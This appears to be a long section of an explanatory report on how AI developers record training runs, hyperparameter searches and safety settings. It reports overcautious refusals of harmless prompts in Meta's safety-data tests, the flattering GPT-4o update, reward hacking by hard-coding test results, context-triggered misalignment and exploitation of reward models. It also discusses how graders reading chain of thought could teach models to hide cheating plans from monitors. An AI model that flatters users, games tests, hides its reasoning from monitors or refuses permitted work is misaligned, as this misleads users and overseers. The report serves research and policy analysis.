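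| Search | Cost of the search | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, BERT-large (350 million parameters) | About 100% | One pretraining run of that model |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-3 (6.7 billion parameters) | 7% | One pretraining run of that model |
| Porian and colleagues, optimizer settings | About 255% | Their largest single run (901 million parameters) |

Porian and colleagues calculated that they could have reached similar settings with a fourteenth of the compute if they had known which small models were enough. Much of the compute in a search is used because developers don't know this in advance. Deriving the Step Law took nearly a million GPU-hours, but developers can now apply it without running a search of their own. They then have no search to record, and their evidence is the trial history of Li and colleagues, who promised to release their measurements and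 saved models.

These figures cover a few hyperparameters, whereas a laboratory also tests architectures, data and reinforcement learning methods, and abandons some large runs. The ScaleRL study, which was done for research rather than to build a product, used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total, at least four times as many as its largest run. The best public figure for a whole company is an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about 7 billion dollars on compute in 2024, including about 5 billion on research and development, and that the final runs of the models OpenAI released accounted for only a minority of that 5 billion. The estimate relies on press reports and assumptions about each model, and it does not separate the tuning of one model from general research. It still suggests that most of the research and development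 spending went to work that a description of the final run would leave out.

Official counts of a model's cost or compute may also leave out the search for settings. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, examine laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than 6 million dollars, but that figure excludes the training of R1, another model whose outputs V3 learned from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving discarded branches of development out of such counts. Casper and colleagues want developers to include them, along with models trained for comparison and not chosen. They would exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, if the developer justifies the exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. Such a report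 would list the cost of each part of the search, which most developers do not publish.

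## 2022 onward: run logs are published and frontier laboratories stop publishing settings

Developers use small runs to plan the final run, but engineers often have to change the plan partway through because processors fail or the loss jumps without warning. In 2022 Meta and BigScience, an international group of researchers, published records of these problems and changes for models about as large as GPT-3. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing even its size. Some open projects now publish more about their runs than Meta did, while several large companies do not disclose basic facts about their models' design.

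### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta built OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, to roughly match GPT-3 and to let researchers study it. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, say they mostly copied GPT-3's hyperparameters, for transparency and to reduce the risk of instability. In the smaller OPT models, the peak learning rate falls from 0.0006 at 125 million parameters to 0.00008 at 66 billion. It rises to 0.00012 at 175 billion, and the section on training settings gives no separate reason for the increase.

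According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, Meta also released a 114-page logbook of the on-call engineers' work. The run used about a thousand graphics processors from November 2021 to January 2022. Lockwood estimates that they did useful training for only 52 to 59 per cent of that time. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones.

The loss also diverged several times. The engineers would then return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model), lower the learning rate and continue. They chose the checkpoint by looking at the size of the last layer's outputs and at a factor the software used to scale the loss. The software needed this factor because OPT-175B stored its parameters in 16 bits, a format that rounds very small numbers to zero. To preserve small gradients, it multiplied the loss by a large factor before computing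 the gradients, then divided them by the same factor. It reduced the factor when the enlarged gradients became too big for the format, so a factor falling towards zero meant that gradients kept overflowing. The team restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs shrank instead of growing.

Early in the run the engineers also tightened *gradient clipping*, which shortens any gradient $g$ that is longer than a limit $c$:

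$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

They lowered the gradient-clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3. A gradient of length 2 had been cut to half its length, and was now cut to 15 per cent. AdamW rescales gradients, so shrinking all of them equally would change little. Clipping mainly prevents one abnormal batch from outweighing the others.

The engineers replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss factor sometimes rescued the run, but not always. Susan Zhang, who worked on the model, warned in an abstract for the MLSys Seminar that such experimentation would look "rather haphazard" because the team lacked the computing time to test every choice.

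The logbook therefore contains something close to a trial history, including failures, of changes made during the run. It is much less useful for determining cause and effect, because when the engineers went back to a checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, they changed two things at once and could not afford a parallel run that changed only one.

### What causes a loss spike

There is a simple reason why a lower learning rate can help. Near a minimum, the loss as a function of one parameter looks like a valley, $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hx$, so one step of plain gradient descent gives

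$$x \leftarrow x - \eta h x = (1-\eta h)\,x.$$

If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further up the opposite side. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 25$, the distance from the minimum grows by half at each step. With half that learning rate, the distance shrinks to a quarter of its previous value at each step.

Real loss surfaces have steep and flat regions, so a model thrown out of a steep valley may settle in a flatter one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model with two parameters and a learning rate of 0.95, in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of $2/0.95 = 2.11$. It is not known whether the same mechanism causes the spikes in large runs.

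Google took a different approach with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the PaLM team saw roughly 20 spikes and dealt with them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had set off the spike. When the team trained on the same data from a different checkpoint, there was no spike, so the data caused spikes only in combination with a particular state of the model. Skipping data changes the training set, so a record of the run must list the skipped data. HITY Workshop's *HITY Protocol*, a set of notes on talks about large models, adds that tests on a 62-billion-parameter model had not settled which learning rate would suit the 540-billion-parameter model. The team addressed this with a schedule in which the rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of steps.

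Training problems sometimes do come from the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, traces two early spikes to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated thousands of times. The team also found duplicated text at the same position in each of the 16 parts of its data, which made the loss dip 16 times in every phase of training. The team left the duplicates in because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult, and few published records include a decision like this to leave a known fault in place.

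BigScience trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in public. *BLOOM* (2022) describes how hundreds of researchers collaborated on the model and trained it for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a French government-funded supercomputer. The group that selected the architecture published its test models, code and weekly meeting notes, so outsiders can follow its discussions as well as see the result. BigScience's notes on instability list remedies such as a longer warmup, a lower $\beta_2$ and a new random seed, though changing the seed usually just moved the problem to another point in the run.

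A fix that worked for one team may not work for another. Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model, kept a public account of a spike after which the loss never returned to its previous level. The team tried skipping the problematic step, much as Google had, and replacing its optimizer with Muon, which looked good at first, but neither solved the problem.

### Counting the branches that engineers discarded

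Each time a team returns to an earlier checkpoint, it abandons the training done since then, and a graph of the path that led to the released model leaves that work out. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, shows how much training such a graph can omit. It documents six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and comes with public training logs.

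The team counts spikes by a fixed rule. For the loss $y_t$ at step $t$, it computes

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t},$$

where $m_t$ is the median loss over the preceding 1 per cent of the run and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance from that moving median. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5. In the first phase of the largest model's pretraining, the rule finds 83 spikes on the path to the released model and 184 on discarded branches. A reader who had only the final path would miss 69 per cent of them. The 184 do include repeats, because a stretch of training that spikes again when the team reruns it counts again.

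Software responded first to each loss spike. Every 30 minutes it checked the recent losses, and if ten consecutive steps were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it restarted the run from a checkpoint saved before the spike. The team deliberately set no limit on these restarts, because repeated failures from the same checkpoint are a sign to engineers that the checkpoint itself may be bad and that the run should go back further. Near the end of the first phase, the run resumed from one checkpoint more than 40 times before it got past a bad stretch.

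Pretraining of the largest model restarted 40 times from a checkpoint older than the latest one. The deepest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, nearly half as many as GPT-3 was trained on. In one case, five of the six attempts that reached a certain step spiked there. The run then got past that step after a rollback of about 3,500 steps, with the learning rate unchanged. This weakens the evidence from OPT-175B that lowering the learning rate helps a run recover, because its engineers rolled back and lowered the rate at the same time. Some of those recoveries might have happened without the lower rate, although Zhang and colleagues saw clear effects on validation error when they changed it.

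### What the GPT-4 report withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then refined with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI attributes these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It does not say which reason applies to which omission, so readers cannot tell whether it withheld settings such as the learning rate for safety or competitive reasons.

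OpenAI did disclose in the report that part of BIG-bench, a collection of test questions, got into the training data by mistake, so it left those results out. The report's loss forecast shows that the final run went as expected, but not what OpenAI did in it. OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

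*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to estimate the undisclosed size of the training set from the scaling laws in the report. One set of assumptions gave about 28 trillion tokens. Another, for a network that uses only part of its parameters on each token, gave 2 trillion tokens and about 1.1 trillion parameters. The paper describes the second estimate as more realistic, but the fourteenfold difference shows how little the published facts constrain the answer.

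### The case for secrecy

Competition is the simpler of OpenAI's two reasons, since developers do copy each other's published settings. The K2 Team began its search for a batch size for its largest model near the 63 million tokens that DeepSeek had published for V3. It also took the dimensions of three smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series.

However, copying a value without the search behind it can go wrong, as it did for the AdamW baselines that used GPT-3's learning rate. The K2 Team's own tests favoured half of its initial batch size. Publishing the search as well would help both science and rivals more than publishing the value alone, so the commercial objection remains. A developer might overcome it by waiting to release a model's record until its successor is on sale, when the settings are worth less to competitors.

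The safety argument for withholding settings is that a full recipe makes it cheaper to build a capable model without safeguards, and that a detailed description of a safeguard can help people get around it. For ordinary hyperparameters, the cost of training limits the first danger. Training OPT-175B took about a thousand processors two months, even though its team had copied most of GPT-3's settings. A published learning rate would most help those who can already afford a large run, a small group that could include a hostile government. The second danger is more serious for settings such as the cutoff of a data filter, because an attacker might learn from the precise value what passes through.

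Laboratories can also object that records take time to keep and that a learning rate is no guide to whether a model is safe. Keeping a log probably takes little extra work, since engineers who hand over a run between shifts need notes anyway. Preparing it for publication takes more, because someone must remove confidential material. The objection about learning rates is largely right, since nobody can tell from a value of 0.00012 whether a model will help with a cyberattack. But OpenAI withheld the whole training method, which would also include the weight of any penalty for harmful answers. The objection supports keeping some settings secret, but it doesn't justify treating them all alike.

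### The case for publication

The main benefit of publication is that outsiders can check what a developer claims. With the K2 Team's logs, a critic could recount the spikes under a different rule or look for a rollback that the report describes wrongly. But the developer writes the log, and an omitted entry may leave no trace. Even if it does, few readers will study 114 pages of engineers' notes closely enough to notice.

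The AI company Gensyn has tried to let outsiders check a training run without having to trust the published record. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose every training step can be repeated on an ordinary computer and compared, bit for bit, with the published result. Different processors normally give slightly different results even with the same code and data, because they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, while adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. Gensyn's software fixes the order of the operations and of the data. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so many people would each check a few steps.

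Gensyn calls the result "fully auditable", but its method checks only that the developer followed the stated recipe. A run with a badly chosen learning rate would pass, because the replay would reproduce it exactly. Fixing the order of operations also slows the computation, and the company has demonstrated the method only on a small model.

Publication also spreads practical knowledge. Meta AI hoped that the OPT logbook would help newcomers, and later teams refer to how Meta and Google handled loss spikes. Marin's experience suggests that this knowledge does not always transfer to a new run, but a newcomer who reads both accounts at least knows that skipping data sometimes fails. This benefit depends on teams publishing their failures as well as successes.

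The last benefit is that runs can be compared. The K2 Team applied one spike-counting rule to all six of its models and found that its 7-billion-parameter model was less stable than its 32-billion-parameter one. Comparing runs from different developers is harder, since each developer measures loss on its own data and decides for itself what counts as a restart. A common format would solve part of the problem. Confidential disclosure to an auditor or regulator would allow checking without helping competitors, but other developers would learn little from it.

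### How much of a search the open reports contain

The table compares the GPT-4 report with two of the more detailed records.

| | OPT-175B (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | K2-Horizon, largest model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00012, then several cuts | Withheld | 0.00014 |
| Batch size | 2 million tokens | Withheld | 34 million tokens |
| Where the settings came from | Mostly GPT-3 | Small runs, with no values given | Small runs and other developers' models |
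| Search before the run | Some tests of data at 1.3 billion parameters | Withheld | Trials of learning rate and batch size, in summary |
| Failed attempts during the run | Yes, in the logbook | Withheld | Yes, including discarded branches |
| Reason for the choices | Transparency and stability | Withheld | Results of the small runs, budget and practical limits |

The K2 Team published enough detail about its choice of batch size for readers to dispute it. The team trained small models with 54 combinations of three widths, two batch sizes and nine learning rates, then compared the best result for each batch size at each width. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7, 5.1 and 3.4 per cent. Validation loss fell by only 1.1 and 0.4 per cent at two of the widths and rose by 0.1 per cent at the third. The team halved its target batch size on this evidence. A critic could object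 that the validation results barely support the decision, or that a quarter of the original batch might have been better still, since the team tried only two sizes and the smaller one did better.

Its learning-rate rule leaves some room for judgement. In its trials, the best rate, $\eta$, was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters in use, $N$, so $\eta\sqrt{N}$ should be about the same for every model. With $N$ in billions, $\eta\sqrt{N}$ ranges from 0.00068 to 0.00086 across the six models. The largest model uses 23.6 billion parameters per token, so any rate between 0.00014 and 0.00018 would have fitted that range. The team chose 0.00014. The rule alone does not explain that choice, but a lower rate is more cautious in a run with many spikes.

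The report also summarises these trials instead of listing them. It reports choosing the best learning rates for one group of models "among completed runs", which doesn't show how many runs failed or at which rates. The release includes logs of 58 training runs, but these all belong to the six released models and exclude the small trials.

Other open projects publish most of what a run used and produced. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle promises to release every stage, checkpoint and data point behind its models. Such a release lets researchers trace an answer to the text it came from, but to explain why a setting was chosen, they would also need records of the runs that Ai2 rejected.

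When developers build on another developer's model, any gaps in that model's training record carry over to theirs. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research assistant that Ai2 and others trained with an openly available method. They started from another developer's model, whose pretraining data and recipe are not fully public. Anyone studying why DR Tulu behaves as it does can therefore examine the last stage of its training but not all of the earlier ones.

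### Missing details in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning reports have had similar gaps. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that solves mathematical problems by reasoning at length, and described GRPO, the algorithm behind it. Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to get comparable results, and reported in *DAPO* (2025) that plain GRPO brought an openly available 32-billion-parameter model to 30 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for the same starting model. Yu and colleagues concluded that published reports left out key details.

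One of the problems they found follows from GRPO's formula. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. As the model improves, it gets every answer right on more problems, so a growing share of each batch is wasted. Yu and colleagues discarded such problems and drew new ones until the batch was full. This change, the last of several, raised the score from 42 to 50 per cent, though it might have added more or less if the changes had been made in a different order.

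They released their code and data along with the settings. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell from this whether its engineers had used the same remedies. The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included more of the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each.

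The averages are only roughly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, in which companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

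Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

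Three of the 2025 indicators concern training methods. A company earns one point each for disclosing all stages of development, explaining the objective of each stage, and releasing code that lets others train and run the model. The published definitions of the indicators on development and on the model, including these three, do not require companies to disclose hyperparameters, search spaces or numbers of trials. Training code may contain some of the hyperparameter values, but a company could earn all three points without explaining how it chose any of them.

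The index's closest indicator to hyperparameter search covers the total compute used to build a model, including experiments. That figure could be revealing, because research and development can take ten times as many resources as the final training, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, which adds that most laboratories leave it out of their reported carbon footprints. The index also covers which safeguards a company applied after pretraining and how well they worked, but the definitions do not mention the safeguards' settings. IBM's 95 points are therefore not evidence of whether it kept a trial history.

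## 2022 onward: safety settings join the training configuration

A safeguard in training is often a single number or one sentence of instructions. OpenAI in 2022 and Meta in 2023 published several such settings in the same reports as their learning rates and batch sizes. Later evidence comes mostly from smaller experiments and companies' accounts of what went wrong.

### The KL penalty

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the optimizer trains the language model to earn high scores from it. The reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training the language model finds answers that exploit them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, the version before reinforcement learning.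 They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to a prompt, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model does. If the two models behave identically, the divergence is zero. If the starting model answers "yes" or "no" equally often and the trained model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.37$. The contributions from the hundreds of word choices in a long answer can add up to much more.

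Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, and the developer chooses $\beta$. Suppose training could produce either of two policies (ways of answering). Policy A gains 2 points of reward at a divergence of 10, and policy B gains 3 points at a divergence of 60.

| | Reward gained | Divergence | Net score at β = 0.01 | At β = 0.02 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
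| Policy A | 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Policy B | 3 | 60 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 |

Training would favour B at the lowest value of $\beta$ and A at the highest. If B's extra point comes from exploiting the reward model, the choice of $\beta$ determines whether the model learns to exploit it.

The value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. At $\beta = 0.03$, A scores higher than B, 1.7 to 1.2. If the developer doubled every reward and left $\beta$ alone, B would score higher, 4.2 to 3.7.

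*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the penalty for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 and applied the penalty at every token. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some public tests, such as reading comprehension, so the team mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, with a weight of 27.8.

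The appendix describes part of the search for other settings. For supervised fine-tuning, the team compared seven learning rates for its smaller models and five for the largest. It selected the final models by their reward-model scores, which it had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss did.

One of InstructGPT's most important safety settings was an instruction to the contractors who labelled its training data. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. They left making the same change in training to later work, partly because a model that learns to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. Without the labelling instruction, a reader who had every number in the configuration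 would misjudge what the reward encouraged.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far a developer can push a model towards a high reward before its answers get worse. Testing this with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the gold model to score the results.

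The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, among other things. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is 1.8 at a divergence of 20, and the score returns to zero at a divergence of 148. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the one it started from. A developer who watched only the small reward model's score would see steady progress throughout.

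In these experiments, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence that training reached, so a KL penalty did not raise the peak. A larger $\beta$ only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping the run. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default values. If the result holds more widely, an outsider needs to know the final divergence at least as much as $\beta$.

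They also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. A proxy run on a small model might therefore show where to stop training a large one, but two sizes are weak evidence for a model hundreds of times larger.

The amount of preference data matters too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models hardly did better than chance. Above that, more data gave better gold scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect. A developer therefore cannot use their work to calculate how much training a given dataset will support.

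Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, with GPT-4 judging quality, and that the same curve fits the results. These methods therefore still need a limit on optimisation, which is a setting to record.

### Llama 2 switches between two rewards

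Meta's report on its openly released chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), discloses more about safety settings than most later reports from large developers. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model might be confused by the tension between the two. It combined their scores $R_h$ and $R_s$, which lie between 0 and 1, by a simple rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

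An example in the appendix shows the threshold's effect. A user asks how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set one up, and the model's explanation scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt had no risk tag, the reward under the rule's threshold of 0.15 would be 0.98. With a threshold of 0.25, the reward would be 0.21, and training would discourage the explanation.

Meta chose a threshold of 0.15 to filter out unsafe answers. On its safety test set, it reports a precision of 0.89 (the share of flagged answers that were unsafe) and a recall of 0.55 (the share of unsafe answers that were flagged). At those rates, for every 1,000 unsafe answers, the threshold would catch 550, miss 450 and wrongly flag about 68 safe ones. Meta accepted many misses to keep false alarms low. The misses matter less than the recall figure suggests, because answers to tagged prompts get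 the safety score anyway. But Meta does not report precision and recall for other thresholds, so readers cannot see how many more unsafe answers a threshold of 0.20 would have caught, or how many more safe ones it would have wrongly flagged.

Meta set the KL penalty at 0.01 for its models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and at 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. It gives no reason for the weaker penalty on the larger models where it reports these values. Meta first put the rewards on a standard scale, partly to balance them against the penalty. OpenAI had only shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero, so Meta's 0.01 may not be half as strict as OpenAI's 0.02.

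Meta trained for 200 to 400 rounds of reinforcement learning and used prompts outside the training set to decide when to stop. To guard against over-optimisation, it checked the results with a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no sign that its own scores had drifted from human preferences.

### How much safety data to use

Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affects the model. It trained six models, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the share rose, the average safety score improved greatly and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same, so these averages alone show no drawback to adding safety data.

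People who talked to the models noticed that those trained with more safety data were overcautious. Models trained with up to 10 per cent of the safety data wrote jokes for a comedy roast when asked, but the model trained with all of it refused and recommended wit without offence. That refusal scored 0.93 on the safety reward model. Meta then trained a classifier to count wrongful refusals and found that their rate rose with the share of safety data. With all the data included, the rate on ordinary prompts was still only about 0.05 per cent, too low to noticeably change an average. It was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

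The content of the safety examples can matter more than their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares examples that contain only a statement of refusal with examples that contain only the reason for it. The table gives the share of harmless but dangerous-looking questions that Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, answered after training.

| Safety examples in training | Refusal statement only | Reason only |
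|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% |

Both versions answered at most 6 per cent of the truly harmful requests. A record that gave the number of safety examples but not their content would omit the choice that had the larger effect on wrongful refusals here.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also change these settings after release. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

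OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

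An invented example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the honest answer's combined score is $0.8 - 0.3w$ and the flattering one's is $0.6 + 0.3w$. The honest answer scores higher only when $w$ is below one third. Raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore make training favor the flattering answer, though neither value looks alarming. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

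The tests before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests that could affect a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

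By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation, and this change quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release.

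### The wording of a training instruction

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The study found that the wording of an instruction used in training changed how far reward hacking generalised to other misbehaviour.

A month earlier, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had tested a related technique in supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on programming answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. In some runs, they added an instruction to each training prompt asking for this kind of cheating. When they removed the instruction, these models cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than models trained on the same answers without it.

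The likely reason is that the model can produce the cheating answers in the examples by following an instruction to cheat, so training puts less pressure on its default behavior to change. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, which fits this explanation.

Small differences in wording had large effects. In another experiment, the team trained a model on mathematics problems in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but it worked far less well when "Respond" replaced "Behave". If a developer recorded only that it had used an inoculation prompt, an outsider could not tell which effect to expect.

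Wichers and colleagues also suggest that, before training, the developer try each candidate instruction on the model and pick the one that provokes the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction provoked correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The measure failed in the fifth case, where the model had not yet learned to follow instructions and none of the candidates provoked any cheating. The trials take little compute because they need no training, so a developer could easily keep a full list of them.

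The technique has a drawback that ordinary tests may not reveal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only when something in the context triggers it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measures this for a variant that uses an invented word for a quarantined environment. On tasks like those in training, the model scored 0.21 for misalignment under the default test prompt. The score was 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. The researchers had chosen the last two as near-synonyms. Testers would have to guess such wording unless they knew the training prompts.

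### What graders can read

Another setting is whether graders see a model's reasoning. Under OpenAI's 2026 guidelines they do not, so that models do not learn to leave plans to cheat out of their reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons why a model's reasoning should stay informative if training does not penalise it. The model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the text should contain thinking that the model actually uses. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. They also released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure it.

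The setting is easy to get wrong. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including the evidence that the exposure had not damaged monitoring. It also reports that Anthropic made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The review drew on discussions with OpenAI staff, and Redwood could judge only the evidence that the company chose to share.

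Recording this setting would take little effort. For each training task, the developer would list which parts of the transcript the grader received, and software could check the list against the grader's actual inputs. Neither the list nor the check would reveal anything useful to an attacker.

### Whether behaviour tests make the record unnecessary

A regulator might reasonably object that none of this matters if the finished model behaves well. Two developers can use the same $\beta$ and get very different models, whereas a test measures behaviour directly. Nobody could have worked out exactly how much GPT-4o would flatter people from the weight of the thumbs-up signal, and users discovered the problem by using the model.

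But testers find only the problems they look for, and knowing the training settings helps them decide what to look for. An outsider who learned that user ratings had become part of the reward would have had good reason to test for flattery. If graders saw a model's reasoning during training, the absence of anything troubling in that reasoning is weaker evidence of good intentions, and more tests that rely on reading it would not resolve the doubt.

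A test result can also mislead when the developer used the test to choose which model to release. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that all wrongly refuse 20 per cent of borderline prompts, tests each on 210 prompts and releases the one with the best result. By luck alone, the winner will refuse only about 15 per cent of its test prompts on average. The published figure would report the test accurately but make the model look better than it is. A trial history would show that there were 20 candidates, and a reader could then ask for the winner to be retested on new prompts.

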